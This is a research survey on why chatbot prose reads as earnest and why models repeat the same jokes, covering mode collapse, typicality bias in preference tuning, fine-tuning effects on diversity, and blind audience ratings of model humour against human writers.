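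In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Essays by those who relied on it heavily had half as many pronouns as essays written without it, and were 69% more likely to take no side. A comic essay usually needs an "I" and an opinion. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who relied on it heavily. The revision experiment doesn't have this weakness, because people and models revised the same drafts.

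The revised essays also contained more positive and negative emotional words. So an essay can become both less personal and more emotional, which is close to what people mean when they call chatbot prose earnest. GPT-4o also greatly overused words such as "camaraderie" and "solace", which would have a similar effect.

### Whether newer models are closer to people

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found that models' default register in news writing became less natural as the models improved. The study compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from two periods, about a year and a half apart, with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. The older models were base models from 2023, including the original LLaMA, and the newer ones were instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

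A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, identified the grammatical constructions in each text. The researchers then measured their variety with the Shannon index,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all constructions that belong to type $i$. This is the average surprisal of a construction drawn at random, given how common each type is. A writer who used one construction for everything would score zero.

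The human paragraphs barely changed between the two periods, but the newer models used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones and a much narrower range of word types. Only 1 to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with about a third of human sentences and 35 to 39% of the base models' sentences. A written joke often relies on a short sentence after a long one, so writing so few short sentences would be a handicap if models also do it outside the news.

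The two generations of models also received different prompts, so the newer models are not necessarily the cause. The base models continued a headline and the first three words of the article. The instruction-tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of perhaps two or three sentences, which could encourage long sentences. The study also can't separate the effects of the models' age from those of their tuning, since all the old models were base models and all the new ones were instruction-tuned. Experiments that follow one model through training could show how variety shrinks at each stage.

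Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, reports that models also vary their phrases less than people do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in 8 million tokens of model text and 870 times in the same amount of human text. The model sample mixes many models and prompts, so these counts are weak evidence about any particular model.

Other comparisons show no consistent trend in either direction. Milička and colleagues concluded that newer and larger models don't necessarily imitate human style better than older and smaller ones. In Nieth and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen models were among the closest to people, ahead of some models many times their size. In the essay revisions, GPT-5 mini departed furthest from the students' style and Claude Haiku generally the least, which suggests a model's developer may matter more than its release date. None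 of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so today's best chatbots may write differently.

### Dense is not the same as literal

These studies all measure how dense, formal or varied prose is, and none measures whether it is meant literally. A program can count nouns without understanding a text, but it can't count irony that way. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) includes "I love your shoes. Great shoes" as a sarcastic example, but a sincere compliment could use the same words. Biber's features would be identical in both cases.

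Another of Biber's dimensions, which compares explicit reference with reference that depends on the situation, comes closest to measuring literalness. "Put it over there", for example, relies on the reader to know what "it" and "there" refer to. Milička and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models consistently shifted texts towards explicit reference, often strongly, while the old base model davinci-002 matched people well. This shift may be bad for humour, which also relies on the audience to supply what the speaker leaves out. But a text can name everything explicitly and still be ironic, as a mock legal contract is.

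Counts of how often models write ironically, or joke without being asked, are hard to find. Research on models and irony mostly tests whether they can interpret it. The study with the sarcastic shoes compares how people and models judge 240 sentences, including sarcasm and slang. *Irony in Emojis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated emojis as more likely to signal irony than people did. A model could detect irony too readily and still never write any, so neither result helps establish how often models are ironic or joke by default.

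Word counts from Reinhart and colleagues hint that the default register isn't strictly literal. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in nearly a quarter of its texts. So many texts are unlikely to have been about weaving, so most uses were presumably metaphors, as in "a rich tapestry of cultures". Such metaphors are too familiar to surprise readers, and they make their subject sound grander, whereas a comic metaphor usually makes it sound less dignified.

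A better test would give people and models the same everyday messages, then have readers who don't know the source of each reply mark every joke and ironic remark. Some of the messages would have to invite playful replies, because answering a tax question without a joke is appropriate and doesn't show that a model is literal by default.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Part of the default is deliberate. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, and defined behaviour as "encompassing tone, personality, response length, and more". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a later version, described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and noted that it could be adapted. Like a good nurse or teacher, a model with these qualities may be funny but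 doesn't have to be.

The Spec lets users change a model's style without asking outright. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) distinguished rules that a user must override explicitly from guidelines that can give way to "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". In its example, a user's request for the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user's banter could be enough to permit a joke. The models that Reinhart and colleagues tested hardly used some obscenities, even with 500 words of context. Those models were older than this version of the Spec, so the result doesn't show that they broke it, but it does show how strong a default can be when the only evidence against it is the surrounding text.

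OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of the detailed style guidance and added guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a person prefers. It also asked models to follow relevant social and professional norms. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing the list of changes, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

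This gives a model more room to joke with someone who has enjoyed its jokes before, and social norms also give it a reason to stay serious at a funeral. It may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. KIberblick quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The studies of model prose all came out before the revision, so they can't show whether it had any effect.

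A model's default style also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation and that users normally don't see, so the same trained model can have more than one default. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue texts under a short system prompt, then under a leaked copy of the long one ChatGPT used in November 2023. Under the long prompt, its style was considerably further from the human writers' and closer to GPT-4's. The long prompt contained no instruction to continue a text, so the researchers added one after each chunk of text, which may account for some of the change.

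This explains the earnestness of chatbots better than their density. A company that asks for warmth and helpfulness will probably get earnest answers, but it has no reason to ask for five times as many participial clauses. Meta's Llama models also write densely, though OpenAI's document doesn't govern them, so the density looks more like a side effect of training.

### The case for a straight default

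There is a good practical argument for the earnestness. People use chatbots for a lot of ordinary work, and Abdulhai and colleagues list revising emails and drafting professional documents among the common uses. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula gains little from a pun, and a joke in a reply about a biopsy result could be cruel. David West Brown, a researcher who worked with Reinhart, told Johndrow that he wants his doctor's notes to be accurate and doesn't much care whether they sound like his doctor. He would, however, care about the voice of a job application.

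The argument depends on how costly a misplaced joke is. Suppose a joke brings a benefit $b$ if the user welcomes it and has a cost $c$ if they don't, while a straight answer has neither. If the chance that the user welcomes it is $p$, joking is worthwhile only when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a misplaced joke does nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good, a model should joke only when the chance that the joke will be welcome is above 90%. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration. A comedian in a club can assume the audience came to laugh, but a chatbot often has only one typed line to go on, and that line may not show whether a question about divorce comes from a law student or from someone whose spouse left that morning.

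A developer may also overestimate the harm that jokes do. Users complain about jokes that offend them, but few complain when a chatbot could have made a joke and didn't. A company that relies on complaints will therefore see the harm done by jokes more clearly than the pleasure lost without them. Comedians who have worked with chatbots do complain about the chatbots' caution, but they are a small and unusual group of users.

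Even if the argument is right, the default it supports should change as the model learns more about the user. Someone who writes "I have burnt the soup, which I didn't know was possible" has given a good deal of evidence that they would welcome a joke, even without asking for one. The argument also doesn't justify the dense prose, since a model can leave out jokes and still write short sentences with pronouns. Such sentences would make it easier to add a joke when the user seems to want one.

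## Why models repeat the same jokes

People who ask a chatbot for a joke usually don't specify the subject, length or type. Thousands of jokes would do, but chatbots tend to give the same few. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few typical outputs when many would work. Its causes are still in dispute.

### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

The best-known count comes from Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* Between 22 and 31 January 2023, they asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times, using ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opening a new conversation each time. They collected 1,008 jokes, because one wording sometimes produced several. Over 90% were repeats of the same 25, and the wording of the request made no noticeable difference.

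Four jokes made up half the total: a scarecrow won an award for being "outstanding in his field" (140 times), a tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing (122), a maths book was sad because it had too many problems (121), and scientists didn't trust atoms because they make up everything (119).

One way to measure repetition is to work out how often two replies picked at random tell the same joke. If joke $i$ appeared $n_i$ times, the chance is

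$$\sum_i \left(\frac{n_i}{1008}\right)^2$$

Based on Jentzsch and Kersting's counts, the chance that two requests produced the same joke was about 7.7%, the same as if each joke were picked at random from a list of 13. Someone who asked for a joke in five separate conversations had a better than even chance of hearing a repeat.

All 25 were existing jokes that an internet search would find word for word. Their frequencies were too uneven to fit the researchers' suspicion that ChatGPT was picking from a fixed list. Some of the rarer replies also contained mistakes. In one stock joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another, a man puts his watch in the blender because he wants to make time fly. ChatGPT twice told of a man who put his money in the blender to make time fly. A program reading from a list wouldn't make this mistake, but one that predicts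 text piece by piece might, since each piece is likely after the one before.

ChatGPT was more inventive when the researchers named a subject, but not much funnier. Asked for a joke about cats, it said a cat put his paw in the air because he wanted to catch a snowflake, which has the structure of a joke but no comic element. Its joke about a physics student who left a lab partner because there was "no chemistry" worked better, though ChatGPT had probably adapted an existing joke. The further a subject was from the stock jokes, the more likely the reply was to lack any comic element. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often this happened.

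The repetition doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand the jokes. ChatGPT gave a valid explanation for 23 of the 25, including puns that depend on sound, such as the bicycle that was "two-tired". But it tended to explain jokes even when they made no sense, and gave a pun on "categorized" as the explanation for one about a cookie that wanted to get "a-cookie-dized". It also didn't identify jokes just by the opening "Why did". The researchers rewrote the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. It recognised all the originals. When they removed either the wordplay or the question-and-answer form, it still called roughly half of them jokes, and when they removed both, it called none of them jokes.

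### Whether newer models still do it

That count is nearly four years old and concerns a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in the contest that supplied news headlines, still cites it as a reason to penalise near-duplicates. This citation suggests that the problem is still familiar to people who build joke-writing systems, but it isn't a new measurement.

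In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had 30 people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). When the researchers simply asked for a joke on a given subject, pairs of jokes averaged 1.83, so they were usually at least somewhat similar in set-up and punch line. Poems averaged 1.90 and stories 2.74. The raters agreed closely about the jokes.

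Giving a model a character to play doesn't necessarily make its jokes more varied. In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind study, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people to tell jokes. Standard descriptions of these people, including ones based on US demographic statistics, led to jokes that clustered around a few repetitive formats. Descriptions that the researchers had optimised for variety led to a wider range, including dry and dark humour. This comparison rests partly on the researchers' own reading of the jokes.

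The evidence about fiction is more extensive. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five prompts. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, with little difference between models. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with stories people posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the people's, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem.

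None of these studies repeats the 2023 experiment on a current chatbot, so they can't show whether the number of frequently repeated jokes is still 25 or is now much higher. But their results make it unlikely that the repetition has stopped.

### How a taste for the familiar could narrow a model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to typicality bias in the people who rate model outputs. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and a reward model trained on raters' choices will learn this preference too.

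Zhang and colleagues express the idea as an equation. For a given request, the reward for a reply $y$ is

$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log p(y)+c$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good the reply really is, $p(y)$ is the probability the base model gives that reply after the request, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $c$ is a noise term that is the same for every reply to the request. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so if $\alpha$ is positive, the more surprising of two equally good replies gets less reward.

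Preference tuning then looks for a new set of probabilities, $t(y)$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(t\,\|\,p\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the replies that the tuned model produces. The second is the penalty for moving too far from the starting point. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

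$$t(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Substituting the reward from the first equation turns the bias term into a power of $p(y)$. The noise term multiplies every reply by the same amount, so it disappears in the rescaling. What remains is

$$t(y)\propto p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ equals $1+\alpha/\beta$. The bias raises $\gamma$ above its unbiased value of 1, which shifts probability from unlikely replies to likely ones.

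Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three equally good jokes about cats. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3, and the cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. After rescaling, they become about 78%, 17% and 5%. The first joke has become much more likely, although nobody found it funnier. For these three jokes, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, except that the change is built into the model.

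A less familiar joke can still be more likely than a familiar one if it is better by a large enough margin. In this example, the third joke's true quality score must be about $2.7\beta$ higher than the first's for the two to be equally likely, compared with $0.9\beta$ without the bias. The bias therefore matters most for requests with many good answers of similar quality, and a request for a joke is almost an ideal example. It does little harm to a question about the boiling point of water.

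### How strong the evidence for this bias is

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model replies that people had rated. They took 6,874 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt with equal scores for correctness, and found that a base model tended to give a higher probability to the reply rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

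They also looked at four other collections of preferences. The preferred reply was the more likely one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But this test didn't hold correctness constant, and one collection's preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

These ratings were of helpfulness, so the bias could be weaker for jokes, or even reversed. Raters have good reason to prefer familiar wording in an explanation, but a joke they already know may bore them. The estimate may also count some good judgement as bias, since the more typical of two equally correct replies may be clearer or better organised.

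The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For jokes of 20 tokens, the total is 20 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.03. If $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, $\gamma$ is about 1.3 and the three cat jokes have probabilities of 55%, 28% and 17%, a much milder effect than in the first example. A smaller penalty $\beta$ would make the effect stronger, but the data are better evidence that the bias exists than that it's large enough to explain 25 jokes.

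### Narrowing without typicality bias

Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even if raters don't favour familiar text. Suppose a base model gives two jokes the same probability, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the usual formula for preferences, the first joke's reward is about 0.41 higher. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0$, the tuned model will tell the first joke $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, times as often as the second. The 40% who preferred the second joke will hardly ever hear it, which is a serious problem for humour because people disagree so much about what is funny.

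The repetition may come from the tuning objective, which rewards a model for giving the best-scoring reply rather than a range of good ones. Tuning also includes a penalty meant to keep the model close to its original variety, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites recent theoretical work by GX-Chen and others showing that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee this.

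Both explanations concern preference tuning, but models start losing variety before that stage. The developers of Tulu 3, an open family of models, released a copy after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems, and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between continuations. The base model scored 45.4%. When simply asked for a poem, the version after supervised fine-tuning scored 20.8% and the version after preference tuning with DPO scored 10.8%.

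Each stage roughly halved the variety, and more than two thirds of the total loss came in the first, supervised fine-tuning. That stage involves no choice between two replies, so a bias in such choices can't explain the loss there. A related bias might explain it, if the people who write sample answers also tend to write typical ones. The test used poems, and running it on jokes would take little work and show at which stage the stock jokes take over.

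### What supervised fine-tuning does

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, isolated this stage by starting with models that had no post-training. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a common set of instructions with sample answers, and then gave them short writing tasks. They measured how much the wording of different replies to the same prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model judge scored quality out of 5, based on coherence, consistency and fluency.

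| Base model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 12 billion parameters | 12.7 | 44.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.9 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 8.4 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The replies became better and much more alike. Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest that this happens because the model learns the common patterns in the sample answers and neglects the rare ones, and because it forgets some of what it learned from its original training text. Changing the training objective to counteract both effects restored much of the variety with only a small loss of quality, which supports their explanation.

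This could limit the jokes a model tells. A collection of sample answers may contain the request "tell me a joke" a few times, each with one answer. The model gets the lowest penalty by giving those answers nearly all the probability. Its original training text contained far more jokes, but none of them count as good answers here. If the contractors who wrote the samples chose well-known jokes, the model learned to answer joke requests with jokes of that kind. Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that ChatGPT had memorised the jokes it repeated most during training, perhaps in the RLHF stage, but they couldn't check without access to the training data.

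Larger models may repeat themselves more. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories when asked directly for one. Springer and colleagues think larger instruction-tuned models lose variety because they can fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

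Skobelev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated the same answer too often, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training, all four came close to the human rate. Some models were also too varied at first when writing computer programs, and fine-tuning corrected this too.

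The two results are compatible. Fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its new data. The survey answers came from many people who disagreed, while an ordinary instruction dataset gives one polished answer per request. So supervised fine-tuning needn't cause stock jokes, but it probably will if the examples contain few jokes.

### When the favourites come from the tuning data

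The lighthouse stories are a test of the typicality account. If tuning only sharpened the base model's tendencies, an instruction-tuned model's characteristic words should already be common in the base model's training text. Hamilton and Mimno found that words such as "Elara" were rare in both that text and published literature. The words did appear in preference data that was probably used to train all the current models. Even there, such stories were uncommon, since many of the others involved copyrighted characters or adult content.

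A few examples can apparently have a huge effect, and a model's favourites don't have to be typical of human writing. One possible reason is that developers filter out adult and copyrighted material, or train models to avoid it, leaving the lighthouses, but the study's summary doesn't settle this.

The typicality account fits ChatGPT's 25 jokes better than it fits Elara, because the jokes are all over the web and a base model would probably assign them high probability too. But they would also be natural choices for a contractor asked to write a sample joke, so the jokes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

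Chat templates, the fixed markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins, may also contribute to the repetition. Since the same markers surround every fine-tuning example, they could come to trigger a narrow style by themselves. Zhang et al. and Springer et al. both cite work by Yun et al. in support of this. Templates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Klypa and Cherednichenko ran a post-trained Qwen 3 model without one, it kept producing step-by-step reasoning, even when asked to continue a story.

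The balance between these causes probably varies from model to model, since no single cause fits the results of two studies that Skobelev and colleagues cite. In a comparison by Karouzos and others, some model families lost most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. In an earlier study by Kirk and others, RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in following instructions.

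### Jokes a model knows but seldom tells

A model that repeats itself may have lost the ability to produce other jokes, or it may still produce them, but rarely. A very large sample can help distinguish the two. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects from 16 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66%. Models from Mistral began one poem in six with "in twilight's hush". Each model also rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, but seldom drew on that range. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems.

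That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. There were only 1,442 human poems, and a larger sample contains more rare rhymes, which tends to raise the share of the top 1%. The human poems were also by published poets. Even so, the models could clearly use many more rhymes than they normally did. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness and argue that mode collapse hides abilities without destroying them.

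If jokes work the same way, the 2023 count is a good measure of which jokes ChatGPT told most often, but not of the full range it could have told. A joke told once in 10,000 requests had only about a 10% chance of appearing among the 1,008. Rare outputs aren't necessarily good, though. The rare words in the poems included "unrelentless", which means the opposite of what was presumably meant, and Matthews and Hamilton didn't assess whether any of the poems were good. Some of ChatGPT's rare jokes were similarly flawed, like the one about the money in the blender.

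### Why a more varied model isn't a funnier one

If post-training causes the repetition, using the base model might reduce it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with several instruction-tuned versions. In the simplest test, the models had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7, while Meta's instruction-tuned version picked 7 most of the time. No number is a better answer than another, so this resembles the case of the three equally good jokes, in which a small initial preference becomes a large one. Supervised fine-tuning alone had a weaker version of the same effect.

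The researchers then held small poetry contests on four subjects, with five poems each from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two instruction-tuned versions. People compared the poems in pairs and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model won all four contests for originality, one for preference and none for pleasantness. The coffee poem judged most original ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" Overall, people's preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

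Four contests are too few to settle much, but the result suggests another way that preference tuning could make jokes worse. If raters reward whatever is pleasant, a model will learn to write pleasant jokes, and a lot of good comedy is not pleasant. The result also shows that more varied writing can be less preferred, as the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

Base models also don't reliably follow instructions. West and Potts had to keep sampling until they had enough poems of the right length, and Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic. Off-topic outputs would still raise a model's score for variety, for example if it answered a request for a joke about marriage with an advertisement for a wedding venue.

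Repetition doesn't matter to everyone. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people mostly retell jokes too. A child who asks ChatGPT for one joke may be delighted with the scarecrow joke. Repetition matters to people who ask again, writers who want something new, and anyone who hears the same joke from several friends who used the same chatbot.

Repetition also makes it harder to find a good joke by asking many times, because extra attempts help only if they produce different jokes. Of 200 jokes from ChatGPT in January 2023, about 180 would have come from the same set of 25 jokes.

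## How audiences and comedians rate model humour

Researchers have tested whether language models amuse people by mixing the models' jokes with jokes by human writers, hiding the source and having an audience rate them. In these blind tests, audiences have often rated the models' jokes about as highly as the human writers' jokes. Comedians who tried to write with language models have been much less impressed.

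### ChatGPT against amateurs and *The Onion*

*How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) reports two blind tests of ChatGPT 3.5, both from autumn 2023. In the first, 105 American adults from an online panel each wrote one answer to each of nine prompts. Three prompts asked for a funny new meaning for an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", and three had a blank to fill, such as the name of a lesser-known room in the White House. The other three asked for an insult. In one, a friend sings terribly and asks how it was, and the reply to complete is "To be honest, listening to that was like". ChatGPT got the same instructions but wrote 20 answers to each prompt.

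Another 200 people each rated 54 of the answers, half of them ChatGPT's, from 0 ("not funny at all") to 6 ("very funny"). ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the human answers 2.20. Of the raters, 69.5% scored ChatGPT higher on average, 26.5% scored the people higher, and 4% scored the two equally. ChatGPT did best at insults, where it beat 87% of the human writers. The insult result surprised the researchers because OpenAI designs ChatGPT to avoid offensive language. ChatGPT did worst at filling in blanks, where it beat 63% of the human writers.

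Neither average reached 3, the middle of the scale. ChatGPT was funnier than the amateurs, but the typical rater didn't find either very funny.

The second test compared ChatGPT with professional writers. Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from the "Local" section of *The Onion*, an American satirical news site, and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 psychology students each rated five of ChatGPT's headlines and five of *The Onion*'s. *The Onion* averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The top-rated headline was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly". The researchers searched online and found no evidence that ChatGPT had copied its headlines.

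This result doesn't show that ChatGPT was as good as the professionals. Given the reported statistics, *The Onion*'s true lead could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.3 points. More students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines (48.8%) than ChatGPT's (36.9%), and the rest had no preference. ChatGPT also had 50 of the professionals' own headlines to imitate, so it didn't have to invent the format or the deadpan voice. The researchers chose a section with timeless subjects because ChatGPT 3.5 lacked information about the latest news, so they didn't test topical satire.

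### How a repetitive model scored well

Earlier in 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT kept telling the same 25 jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz think their own results differed because of the prompts. "Tell me a joke" supplies no situation or constraint, whereas their prompts supplied one or the other, and most also included examples. A stock joke also can't provide a new meaning for "C.L.A.P.", so the task forced ChatGPT to produce something else.

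They also asked for 20 answers at once, so the model could use its earlier answers as context for later ones and avoid repeats more easily. If 200 people had each opened a new conversation and asked for one funny room in the White House, many might have got the same room. A rater also saw only three of ChatGPT's 20 answers per prompt, and might not have noticed if all 20 followed one formula.

The competition in the first test was also weak. The human writers were members of the public who earned $2.58 for nine jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz excluded another 18 people who admitted copying their answers from an AI tool, a website or social media, but had to rely on people's honesty.

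Averages can also hide the best jokes. Suppose a model writes 100 jokes that all score 2.6, while people write 90 that score 1.9 and 10 that score 5. The model has the higher average, 2.6 to about 2.2, but a comedian looking for material would choose the ten jokes that scored 5, all written by people. *The Onion* test doesn't fit this pattern, since ChatGPT wrote two of the four top-rated headlines.

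### Newer models and stronger opponents

In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025), 98 people rated captions for popular meme images. People working alone wrote 150 of the captions, people who could consult GPT-4o wrote 150, and GPT-4o wrote 150 by itself. GPT-4o's own captions were the funniest on average, but people wrote most of the four funniest.

Both findings should be read with some caution. GPT-4o's lead came mainly from memes about work, and the three groups' memes about food and sports didn't differ significantly in funniness. Each image got only about 11 ratings, so luck must have played a part in which four of the 450 came top. Consulting GPT-4o helped people think of more captions, but the ones they chose were no funnier than those of people working alone.

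Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, gave three newer models stronger opponents. They used Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players respond to an odd prompt with a punch line. The human answers came from two websites where players vote for the funniest. For each of 200 prompts, the researchers took the answers with the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes, and got one answer from each model. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4. These are the averages for funniness, novelty and relatability, which measured how easily the rater could understand the situation and feelings involved:

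| Source of the answer | Funniness | Relatability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Players, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Players, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.14 |

For one prompt, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. The winning player complained that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" In GPT-4.1's line, the speaker asked whether tearing the coupon made it "zero calories". The audience can work out from the player's line what the coupon was for and why someone would tear it up. GPT-4.1's line has the rhythm of a joke, but it's hard to see what calories have to do with a coupon. Raters gave the player's line 2.00 for funniness and GPT-4.1's 0.75.

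Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is relatability, the quality most closely associated with funniness in the human ratings. But Gemini nearly matched the average player on relatability, so the weakness appears mainly in comparison with winning answers. Each winning answer was the best of at least ten entries, or at least a hundred on one of the sites, while each model had a single try. A fairer test of the models' best work would let each model write a hundred answers and have people vote on those too.

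Lemmens and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on roasts, the comic insults that performers deliver to a celebrity's face. In *The Roast of GPT4o*, from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, they had people rate snippets of its roasts and of roasts from the television channel Comedy Central. The ratings didn't differ significantly, and people were poor at guessing which were which. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o kept using certain phrases to sound like a comedian, which would be much easier to notice in a whole evening of roasts than in a snippet.

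Making a model bigger doesn't clearly make it funnier. In the same proceedings, Agrawal and Mamidi describe jokes on 50 themes by five Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Human raters found no significant overall difference in quality. They preferred the largest model when the researchers counted only the themes on which the raters agreed, but this excludes the disagreements, which are much of what makes humour hard to rate.

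The SemEval contest of 2026 used blind human votes too, but every joke in it came from an AI system. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes the system that ranked first in English, with an Elo score of 1041. Elo scores come from chess. If one system's score is $d$ points higher than another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The English winner should therefore get about 56% of the votes against a system with a score of 1000, which is a modest lead. Because the votes were comparisons, a system could win without making anyone laugh.

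### Jokes performed aloud

A joke on a screen lacks a performer's timing and voice. Researchers can allow for this by having the same comedian deliver both the human and the AI jokes. Winters and Van der Stockt (2024), in *Evaluating Humor Generation in an Improvisational Comedy Setting*, did this on Dutch-language national television. For each of nine audience suggestions, three comedians each improvised one joke and performed another written by GPT-4. Forty people rated the 54 jokes on a four-point scale.

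The comedians' jokes averaged 2.67 and GPT-4's averaged 2.59. Between each comedian's two jokes on the same suggestion, raters preferred the human one 34.6% of the time and GPT-4's 29.7% of the time, and otherwise scored them equally. GPT-4's jokes got more votes for best joke, the opposite of the result for memes. But these AI jokes were selected from a larger number of outputs, which would have removed some of the worst ones. The comedians were also improvising, and might have written better jokes with more time.

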